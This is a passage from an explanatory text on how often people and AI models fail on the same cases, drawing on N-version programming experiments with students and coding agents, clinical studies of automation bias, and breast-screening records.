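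Bastani and Cachon's research also supports using tools that are predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others. A reviewer who knows where a tool tends to fail can concentrate on those cases, where errors are common enough to be worth looking for.

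## Experiments with many programs for one specification

Researchers can observe shared difficulty directly by running many programs written for the same specification on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs written for one specification of a simplified anti-missile system. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of them, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the other 18. Each program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

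The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They drew a new set of tests for each program, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. They then ran the accepted programs on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

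By this measure the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The average was 702 failures.

### The test of independence

Let p1 to p27 be the programs' failure rates. If the failures are independent, then on any one input

P(no program fails) = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − p27).

Subtracting this from 1, along with the probability that exactly one program fails, leaves P, the probability that two or more fail. If K is the number of inputs on which two or more programs actually failed, out of n, the test statistic is

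z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

The programs' failure rates give an nP of about 126, but K was 1,255, about ten times as large. This makes z equal to 100.51. If the programs failed independently, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

Many of the joint failures involved programs from both universities, so a shared education doesn't explain the result. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. If the two programs failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one. Other pairs never failed together.

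Avizienis and some of his former students objected that a more disciplined development method would have given a different result. In their reply, Knight and Leveson pointed to a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to the one the critics favoured. The experiment's team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

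### What a second or third program was worth

Extra programs can improve reliability even when their failures aren't independent. Knight and Leveson also worked out how often each possible group of three programs would fail if the majority decided. Littlewood and colleagues describe the average group as an order of magnitude more reliable than the average program. Based on the published counts, the failure rate fell by a factor of about 19, from 702 per million inputs to 37. If failures had been independent, it would have fallen to about one per million.

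Reliability varied widely around these averages. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

The same counts also give the joint failure rate of an average pair, the rate that matters for a one-out-of-two system. Both programs failed on about 13 inputs per million. This rate is 54 times lower than that of one program, but 36 times higher than independence predicts.

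### The repeat with coding agents

A coding agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness, that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents built from five harnesses and 23 models. Each agent wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. Of these 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

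Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. Because z was 29.20, Ron and colleagues also rejected independence.

The excess is 3.7 times what independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students, which makes the agents look more independent. But this count treats an input the same way whether two programs fail on it or 20. Among the students, nine-tenths of the shared failures involved two, three or four programs, and never more than eight. The agents' totals add up exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others failed together on ten more. The figures for pairs of agents' programs in this table rest on that reading:

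| | Students' programs | Agents' programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures per million, average program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures per million, average pair | 13 | 57 |
| The same if pairs failed independently | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Failures per million, average majority-voting triple | 37 | 131 |

The average agent's program failed about half as often as the average student's, but pairs and triples of agents' programs failed several times as often as pairs and triples of students' programs. The coincident-failure ratio for an average pair is about 36 for the students and about 550 for the agents.

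The comparison is rough because a failure rate depends on the case profile. Knight and Leveson generated inputs to resemble what Boeing engineers considered realistic use, while Ron and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from all possible inputs. The agents' ratio also depends almost entirely on one set of 419 inputs. With another specification, the agents might have shared several such weaknesses or none.

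These results also give rough estimates of the two difficulty functions. For the agents, θ(x) was about 0.38 on the 419 inputs (18 of 48 programs) and close to zero nearly everywhere else. For the students, it never exceeded 0.30 (8 of 27), and the hard inputs varied more between programs.

Ron and colleagues consider their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Majority voting cut the mean number of failures from 387.44 to 130.99, and 68% of the triples never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. But one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. If the 18-program reading is right, leaving that program out lowers the mean to 173 for single programs and 123 for triples. Voting therefore protected well against one program with unusual faults, but much less well against the fault that many programs shared, because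 any triple containing two of the 18 fails on all 419 inputs.

### Changing the language, the agent or the model

Different languages and agents are a kind of forced diversity, but here they made little difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, these are the shares that failed on exactly the same inputs:

| | Same | Different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 63% | 55% |
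| Agent | 65% | 55% |

Perfect matches occurred between all three languages. A misunderstanding of the geometry survives translation from Pascal to Rust.

Ron and colleagues did not separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Most harnesses ran models from a single company, so changing the harness usually meant changing the models too. They also ran each combination of model and harness only once, so their results don't show how much two programs from the same combination would have differed by chance.

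The choice of agent did affect whether a program failed at all. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the million inputs. A buyer who could identify such programs in advance would gain more from choosing one of them than from combining three programs chosen at random.

### Where people and agents went wrong

Both experiments used the same specification, so they offer a rare chance to see whether the same parts of a task are hard for people and models. Three of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the agents' most common mistake appeared mostly in two of these. If the points form a triangle with an angle over 90 degrees, the smallest circle that contains them has the longest side as its diameter. Many programs instead calculated the circle through all three points, which is larger, and much larger if the points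 are almost in a line. As a result, these programs reported that points didn't fit when they did.

Ron and colleagues blame the specification for most of the errors, but its wording doesn't seem to have caused this one. The condition is whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle", which doesn't suggest a circle through all three. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the students' shared faults came from the specification, which another team's experiment had already helped to debug. They attributed the two shared faults they described to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and of numerical calculation.

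In one of those faults, four of the 27 students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the program had to round numbers to six significant digits before comparing them, so the answers could differ in borderline cases. In the other, students checking whether three points lie on a straight line considered an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

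Some of the agents had trouble with angles too. Programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle in the opposite direction from the reference program, so 170 degrees became 190. The specification allows either direction, and again the choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but rounding changed the answer in borderline cases. Comparing angles with limited precision was therefore hard for both kinds of author, although they made different mistakes.

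The published descriptions don't show whether the students also confused the two circles. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced the students' failures to their causes in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). Some students had made equivalent mistakes, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, apparently unrelated mistakes made programs fail on the same inputs, because certain inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. For example, three points almost in a line could cause errors in both a calculation about circles and one about angles.

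Programs with the same mistake also often failed on different inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs that contained it, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Comparing lists of faults therefore can't show how often a student's program and an agent's program would fail together. That would require running both sets of programs on the same inputs and counting the shared failures, which neither team did. The experiments show that shared difficulty makes people's programs fail together and makes agents' programs fail together, but they did not measure the covariance between the two groups.

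Even that covariance would describe people and models as builders, but a person who reviews a model's decisions is a judge. The same case can be hard in one role and easy in the other. A student who gets the circle calculation wrong could still see at once from a drawing whether three dots fit inside a circle. Conversely, a radiologist who can explain what a tumour looks like may still overlook one at the end of a long session. In the programming experiments, each author's mistake was already in the code before testing began, so no author could have a lapse on a particular case.

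### More problems and more models

One specification isn't enough to tell whether the agents' shared blind spot is typical. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages from three kinds of instruction: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They had also left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, so the results describe tasks of medium difficulty for these models.

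For each pair of faulty programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, chance would give an average overlap of 4 × 5 / 10 = 2. On ordinary inputs, the overlap was significantly larger than chance in 66% of pairs. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, it was significantly larger in 72% of pairs, but there were about twice as many edge tests, which makes the same degree of overlap easier to detect.

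The chance figure assumes that all the tests are equally hard. Under the Eckhardt-Lee model, programs written without any contact would exceed it too, simply because difficulty varies between tests. The comparison between groups of programs is more informative, since they all faced the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much of the improvement that independence would allow was actually achieved by groups of three programs under majority voting:

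| What the programs shared or varied | All the same | At least two different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Kind of instruction | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and asking for an unconventional solution did very little. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. No combination of two models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone and 0.97 in the strongest combination, with GPT-4.1-mini. In a majority vote, programs from a weaker model can outvote a correct program as well as a faulty one.

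The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of using totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. On another problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they worked through a calculation step by step when a direct formula was available. Four of the models wrote 209 of these, and the strongest models wrote none.

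### Whether better models fail more alike

Newer models have overtaken all twelve that Nogueira and colleagues tested, so it matters how dependence between failures changes with capability. Among those twelve, the stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker models shared. Solutions from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

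Ghanem cites a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that reached the opposite conclusion. They measured how often models make the same mistakes, adjusted for chance, and found that models' errors become more correlated as capability rises. They argue that this weakens the case for using models to oversee other models.

The two findings may be compatible. Nogueira and colleagues mixed strong and weak models, which may fail on different cases. Two strong models may both have stopped making the easy errors but still make the hard ones. In the earlier worked example, a model's coincident-failure ratio rose in this way when it improved only on ordinary cases, and van der Meulen's contest programs showed the same tendency. A developer who replaces a model with a better one therefore can't assume that the old coincident-failure ratio still applies.

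Model names and suppliers are poor predictors of which models will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from how models write. They collected answers by 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program, because two answers that share patterns take less space when compressed together than when compressed apart. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, they repeated the comparison with the contents of each answer shuffled, and kept only the part of the difference that the shuffled versions did not predict.

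They then compared this measure with how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on ten sets of benchmark questions unrelated to the prompts. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, even after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers allowed for differences in how the models wrote.

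Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen for high diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones than randomly chosen groups of similar accuracy. A group gave no answer unless at least three members agreed, so disagreement could sometimes replace a wrong answer with no answer, which helps only if someone else can handle the unanswered question.

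## Experiments in which people decide with a model's advice

The coherence index is the difference between people's failure rates when the model is wrong and when it is right. It reflects both the model's influence and the fact that some cases are hard for people and the model alike. Experimenters can separate these two effects by comparing decisions on the same cases with and without the model's output, or with correct and incorrect output.

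### Prompts on mammograms

Strigini and colleagues modelled the mammogram readers and computer aid from a British trial of a tool called R2 ImageChecker. In that trial, Taylor and colleagues had 50 readers, most of them radiologists, examine 180 sets of mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer. Each reader examined every case twice, at least a week apart, once with the tool's prompts and once without. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to misses or false alarms.

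Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, reanalysed the results according to whether the tool was right. They counted the tool as right on a cancer if it prompted the correct place, and right on a healthy woman if it placed no prompts.

| Readers' errors | Tool wrong | Tool right | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed, without prompts | 57.1% | 14.0% | 43 points |
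| Cancers missed, with prompts | 59.4% | 12.4% | 47 points |
| False alarms, without prompts | 18.9% | 15.5% | 3 points |
| False alarms, with prompts | 20.0% | 9.7% | 10 points |

Readers without prompts did not know the tool's output, so their 43-point gap on cancers came from shared difficulty alone. Seeing the prompts widened the gap by only 4 points.

The tool missed a quarter of the cancers. If its influence caused all 47 points, a perfect tool would lower the readers' miss rate by about 12 percentage points, but if it caused only the extra 4 points, the reduction would be about 1 point.

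Alberdi and colleagues also calculated the largest reduction in missed cancers this tool could have produced. If readers had recalled every correctly prompted cancer and otherwise decided as they did without prompts, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%, but it actually fell to 24.2%.

The readers weren't simply ignoring the tool, though. Sometimes a reader judged a cancer correctly with prompts and incorrectly without them, or the reverse. For cancers the tool had prompted correctly, the decision with prompts was the right one 147 times and the wrong one 113 times. For cancers it had missed, the decision with prompts was right 73 times and wrong 89 times. The difference between the two groups of cancers is statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the test treats the 422 changed decisions as independent when they come from only 60 cancers. Many of the changes also went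 against the tool's output, as one would expect if readers are not perfectly consistent.

The clearest effect was on films of healthy women that had no prompts, where false alarms fell from 15.5% to 9.7%. Readers seem to have found the lack of prompts reassuring. That helps if the woman is healthy but could be harmful if the tool has missed a cancer.

### A test with more of the tool's misses

The trial contained too few missed cancers to measure that harm well. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, of which the tool had missed 20. They kept the set otherwise similar to those in the trial so that readers would treat the tool as they had before.

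Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial examined the new cases with prompts. They caught only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. Either the tool had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard, so the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without prompts. These readers caught 68%. Six experienced readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were, and their assessments suggested that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. The miss rates below leave those six out:

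| Case and tool's output | Errors with prompts | Errors without prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, prompted correctly | 19% | 10% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong places | 45% | 33% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 67% | 46% |
| Healthy, some prompts | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy, no prompts | 6% | 12% |

Alberdi and colleagues concluded that incorrect output had probably made readers' decisions worse. The largest difference, 21 points, was on cancers with no prompts, which fits the idea that readers found an unmarked film reassuring.

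But readers with prompts also missed more of the cancers that the tool had prompted correctly. Of all the cancers that the tool missed, readers with prompts missed about 53% and readers without them missed 38%. The coherence index was therefore about 0.34 with prompts and 0.28 without. It hardly changed because both of the failure rates used to calculate it were higher with prompts.

Readers with prompts recalled fewer women in every row of the table, whether the women were healthy or not. These readers may have required stronger evidence before recalling anyone. The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The 9-point difference on correctly prompted cancers may also be due to chance, as there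 were only ten such cancers.

The six experienced readers guessed what share of their colleagues would recall each cancer, and their average guesses correlated at 0.84 with the number of unprompted readers who recalled it. Such guesses could help anyone who needs to estimate a difficulty function.

### Readers who gained and readers who lost

An average effect near zero can also hide differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the original trial's data on 50 readers and 180 cases. They scored each reader's "discriminating ability" as the share of cancers the reader recalled without prompts, minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled without prompts. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They then used both measures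 in statistical models to predict whether a reader would recall a cancer, with and without the tool.

The 44 less discriminating readers' recall rate for the 45 easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher with prompts (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct decisions in nearly 2,000 readings. The six most discriminating readers' recall rate for the 15 difficult cancers was 14.5 points lower with prompts (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct decisions in 90 readings.

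The tool had correctly prompted most of the easier cancers but few of the difficult ones. Missing prompts could also harm the best readers more on the difficult cancers, because those readers caught 40% of these cancers without prompts, while the other readers caught 29%. A missing prompt can't make a reader miss a cancer they would have missed anyway.

The finding about the best readers is tentative. The analysis was exploratory, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the effects appeared. They also identified the best readers partly from the same unprompted readings that served as the baseline. Some of those six may have had a lucky session, and their results would then have dropped the second time even without a tool. The researchers thought this had little influence. Luck alone would also tend to bring the six back towards the other readers'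 29%, but they dropped to about 26%. With only 90 readings, that difference is weak evidence.

A more recent experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays also found no improvement on average from a model's help. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, warned that giving every doctor the same assistance could help some and harm others.

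### Advice that gives an answer

The mammography tool only pointed to places on a film. Newer models often give a complete answer, which seems to influence people much more.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system called CORA, which uses a language model to answer medical questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For every question, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer. The published counts give these error rates:

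| Physicians' errors | CORA wrong (92 decisions) | CORA right (644 decisions) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before seeing its answer | 48% | 27% | 21 points |
| After seeing its answer | 66% | 10% | 56 points |

Shared difficulty accounts for 21 of the 56 points here, and the other 35 appeared only after the physicians saw the advice. The corresponding increase was 4 points in the mammography trial and 19 points in Campagner and colleagues' data on endoscopists advised by a diagnostic tool.

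Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice, but CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the same decisions. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from simply thinking about the question again.

Physicians' responses to wrong advice varied with how they judged the citations. In 48 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians who thought at least one citation supported CORA abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 decisions. Those who found no support did so in 2 of 25. A person's failure rate when the model is wrong may therefore depend on how convincing the evidence looks. But the researchers didn't vary the citations, and a physician already inclined to believe an answer may also be more likely to see support in its citations.

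Dratsch and colleagues used invented advice to measure how radiologists respond when advice is wrong. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings on a standard scale of suspicion, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating 20% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 80% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rates were 18% and 55%. A test with only correct suggestions would have shown almost no difference between these two groups.

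Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to receive either unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations or recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose the six written cases and could consult the recommendations.

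The group with errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group (an adjusted difference of 14.0 points, 95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Its first-choice diagnosis was wrong in 23.9% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the other group.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half the advice in the error group was unaltered. If the physicians did equally well with unaltered advice in both groups, the three altered cases account for the whole difference. The error group's first-choice diagnosis would then have been wrong in about 38% of the altered cases, which gives a coherence index of about 0.29, or 0.37 using the adjusted difference. Physicians were randomly assigned to receive the errors, so case difficulty can't explain this gap. The wrong advice probably had an even larger effect on physicians who read it, since NEJM Clinician's *When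 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the advice.

No group in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gap came from the benefit of correct advice and how much from the harm of wrong advice. For CORA, where the researchers recorded the physicians' first answers, correct advice lowered the error rate by 16 points and wrong advice raised it by 18.

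### When the model sees the person's answer

The person can also influence the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US clinicians a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. In one group, the model analysed each written case before the clinician did. In the other, clinicians first worked out an answer with conventional resources, then pasted it into the system along with the case. The model's instructions were to complete its own analysis before considering the clinician's answer.

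The model often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it had seen them. The researchers took 29 cases from each group, matched by patient description, and compared the model's diagnoses with those of clinicians who had answered before seeing its output. The model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given the clinician's answer, and in 3% when it had answered first.

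This was an unplanned analysis of 58 cases, and a repeated diagnosis may well be correct. But when the clinician is wrong and the tool copies the mistake, one failure becomes a joint failure. In the sequential model, the tool's failure probability m(x) depends only on the case. Here it also depends on what the clinician wrote, so tests of the tool alone can't measure it.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's. The clinicians in the second group did this, which kept their first answers free of the model's influence. To protect the model's answer too, the system would have to withhold the clinician's answer until the model had given its own, rather than instruct the model to ignore it.

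Clinicians' overall scores were 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the model answered second and 85% when it answered first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. Everett and colleagues suggest that advice may be more persuasive before a clinician has reached a conclusion. Greater persuasion helps when the model is usually right, as it was here, but would hurt on the cases the model gets wrong. The scores do not separate the cases the model got right from those it got wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate the coherence index.

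### Who appears to have made the mistake

A person's response to an error can also depend on where they think it came from. Rigissa Megalokonomou of Monash Business School, with Sofoklis Goulas and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. They told some teachers that a colleague had assigned the grade and others that an AI system had. The work and the error were the same, so any difference between the two groups' responses had to come from what they were told about the source.

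Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes results published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026. Teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally often whether or not they thought AI had assigned them, but they were less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought it came from AI. This widened what the researchers call the grading fairness gap by 22%. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

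Every grade in the experiment was wrong, so the results can't show whether the same teachers would also have been more willing to accept a correct grade from AI. They do show that the failure rate after wrong output, w(x), depends on more than the case and the output. This rate also differs between errors in opposite directions, which is another reason to estimate it separately for misses and false alarms.

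### When the model's error rate changes

Forecasts from the sequential model assume that a better AI model leaves r(x) and w(x) unchanged. In an experiment that tested this assumption, recruiters were told how good their AI model was.

The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* summarises an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported in a 2022 working paper. He asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with a model that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate, and they knew which one they had. Recruiters with the 75% model did better than those with the 85% model. They also spent more time on each application and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically.

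That result is hard to reconcile with fixed failure rates. Suppose, using invented rates, that recruiters with the 75% model fail on 5% of the résumés it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, or 13.75% overall. At the same rates, recruiters with the 85% model would fail on only 10.25%. To do worse than 13.75%, they would have to fail on more than 63% of the résumés the model gets wrong, if they still failed on 5% of the others. Whatever the actual rates were, some increase of this kind must have occurred if wrong advice made failure more likely with the 75% model.

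The mammogram readers behaved differently when the tool became less accurate and nobody told them. In the follow-up by Alberdi and colleagues, the tool missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with a quarter in the original trial. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the original trial. People may therefore adapt to an error rate they know about but fail to notice a change they have to discover. The effect of an upgrade could depend on whether the hospital announces it.

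In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had people learn an AI tool's error rate by watching it work. They showed 577 US adults ten of the tool's attempts to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on more diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

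The average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the observed success rate to continue and cared only about average winnings would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids also fell as errors increased, but by less than a third as much. The comparison is rough because success also depended on how well participants could write instructions for the tool.

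Participants bid an average of 23 cents after the tool made errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after it made errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more.

Where a model makes errors matters to a reviewer at least as much as how many it makes, because people are less likely to catch errors on hard cases. Reviewers who adjust their reliance only to the number of errors will trust a model that fails on hard cases as much as one that fails equally often on easy ones. But the experiment measured willingness to pay, which shows how much people want to use a tool, and didn't test whether they would catch its mistakes.

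### Rare errors and artificial conditions

Measuring how people respond to a good model's errors in a normal mix of cases requires many decisions. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a model's help, and the model was wrong in only 120 of them (2.3%). Even if those 120 decisions were independent, an observed failure rate of 50% among the pathologists would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. At the same model error rate, collecting 400 decisions with wrong output would require about 17,500 decisions in total.

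Researchers therefore add more errors, as Alberdi, Dratsch and Qazi did in different ways. An analyst can reweight the results to match the real mix of cases, but correcting for changes in people's behaviour is much harder. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which mammographers' accuracy under test conditions correlated only weakly with their accuracy in the clinic, where cancer is far rarer.

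These experiments are also too short to measure how people's use of a model changes with experience. The physicians using CORA finished in about half an hour, and nobody told them which of its answers were wrong. Over months of use, people might learn where a model is weak and catch more of its errors, or they might see so few errors that they stop looking. Observers who spent about a month with mammogram readers found that the readers gradually formed expectations about what the tool would prompt. Readers often said they had anticipated a prompt, and sometimes dismissed it because they had already judged the feature benign. Alberdi and colleagues add that in everyday screening, readers can also consult earlier mammograms and discuss a case with colleagues, which an hour-long test doesn't measure.

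Qazi and colleagues could plant an error in ChatGPT's recommendation for any case, including one that ChatGPT would normally get right. Random assignment gives a fair estimate of the coherence index for that case, but the system's failure rate depends most on the cases the model tends to get wrong. People may find those cases harder and be less able to recognise bad advice about them. An experimenter could measure the index for those cases by collecting a model's natural errors, showing them unaltered to some people, and showing others the same cases with the output corrected.

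## Records of the cases that people and models both miss

Breast screening programmes keep the records needed to measure how often people and a model fail together. Years after radiologists have read a set of mammograms, researchers can run a model on the same images and compare both sets of decisions with the cancers that were eventually diagnosed. The covariance formula applies because neither set of decisions was made with access to the other.

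The studies below don't report coincident-failure ratios. All the ratios come from arithmetic on their published figures.

### Two thousand British cancers

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography model on images of 115,973 women from five British screening services, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016. Of these women, 2,001 had cancer. The programme detected 876 of the cancers at that screening. Another 336 were *interval cancers*, found between screenings, and 789 were found at the next screening three years later.

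The first human reader missed 56.3% of the 2,001 cancers and the model missed 45.9%. Kelly and colleagues also give the rate at which at least one of the two flagged a cancer, which is enough to fill in all four combinations approximately:

| | Model caught it | Model missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reader caught it | 774 | 100 |
| First reader missed it | 309 | 818 |

If the misses were independent, both would have missed about 517 cancers (25.8%). They actually missed 818 (40.9%), a ratio of 1.6.

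A ratio of 1.6 is close to the maximum possible at these miss rates. The ratio could not have exceeded 1.8, because the reader and the model can't both miss more cancers than the model misses in total.

The model still complemented the first reader better than a second person did. It missed 73% of the cancers that the first reader had missed, while second readers missed about 90%. But at four of the five services, second readers could see the first reader's decision, which may have made them more likely to repeat a mistake. The model also raised slightly more false alarms than the first reader (5.7% against 4.8%).

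### How joint misses escape the record

A cancer that both the person and the model miss enters the record only if someone finds it later. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes how 18 interval cancers were found in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. Eight were lumps that someone could feel, nine appeared on extra MRI scans for women at high risk, and one was found by chance on a chest scan. Without the MRI scans, half of these cancers might have been found later.

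The length of follow-up can greatly change the measured joint miss rate. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied 723 cancers from two of the British services. The first reader and the model both missed 250 of them (34.6%). Only three of those 250 were among the 352 cancers detected at the original screening, so a study limited to those 352 would have found a joint miss rate of 0.9%.

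If follow-up had not found the 818 joint misses in the larger British study, the record would contain 1,183 cancers. The reader would appear to miss 26% of them and the model 8.5%, and the ratio would be zero. An analyst who assumed independence could estimate the number of unseen joint misses from the other three combinations as 309 × 100 / 774, or about 40, which is about a twentieth of the number that follow-up found.

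Missing cases always make the joint miss rate look too low, but they can push the ratio in either direction. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, doctors followed up the model's flags, so only cancers that every channel missed could go unrecorded. This makes the ratio too low. In a study of old mammograms, nobody acted on the model's flags, so cancers that only the model caught can also go unrecorded. Researchers count these flags as false alarms unless the cancer is diagnosed later. Suzanne van Winkel and colleagues make this point about their own study of Dutch mammograms (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

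When both kinds of cancer go unrecorded, the ratio can be too high. With the British programme's final decision as the human channel, instead of the first reader's, the joint miss rate for the programme and the model was 42% across all 2,001 cancers, and the ratio was 1.6. Without the cancers from the next screening, the joint miss rate halves to 21%, but the ratio rises to 2.8.

Long follow-up can overcount misses, because a cancer found three years later may have been invisible or absent at the time of screening. In Subelack, Morant and colleagues' *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no visible sign of cancer in 82. In such cases, the input is a shared cause of failure for the radiologist and the AI.

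Nobody knows how many of the 818 British joint misses were of this kind. If 400 were invisible, excluding them would raise the ratio from 1.6 to 1.8, but if 775 were, excluding them would lower it to about 1, and the reader and the model would look independent on the remaining cancers.

### What models find among the programme's misses

The share of the programme's misses that the model also misses is less sensitive to follow-up than the ratio. The share stays the same however many of the programme's misses are found later, provided that cancers the model flagged are as likely to be found as those it didn't. In the British study, the share was 75% both for interval cancers and for cancers found at the next screening.

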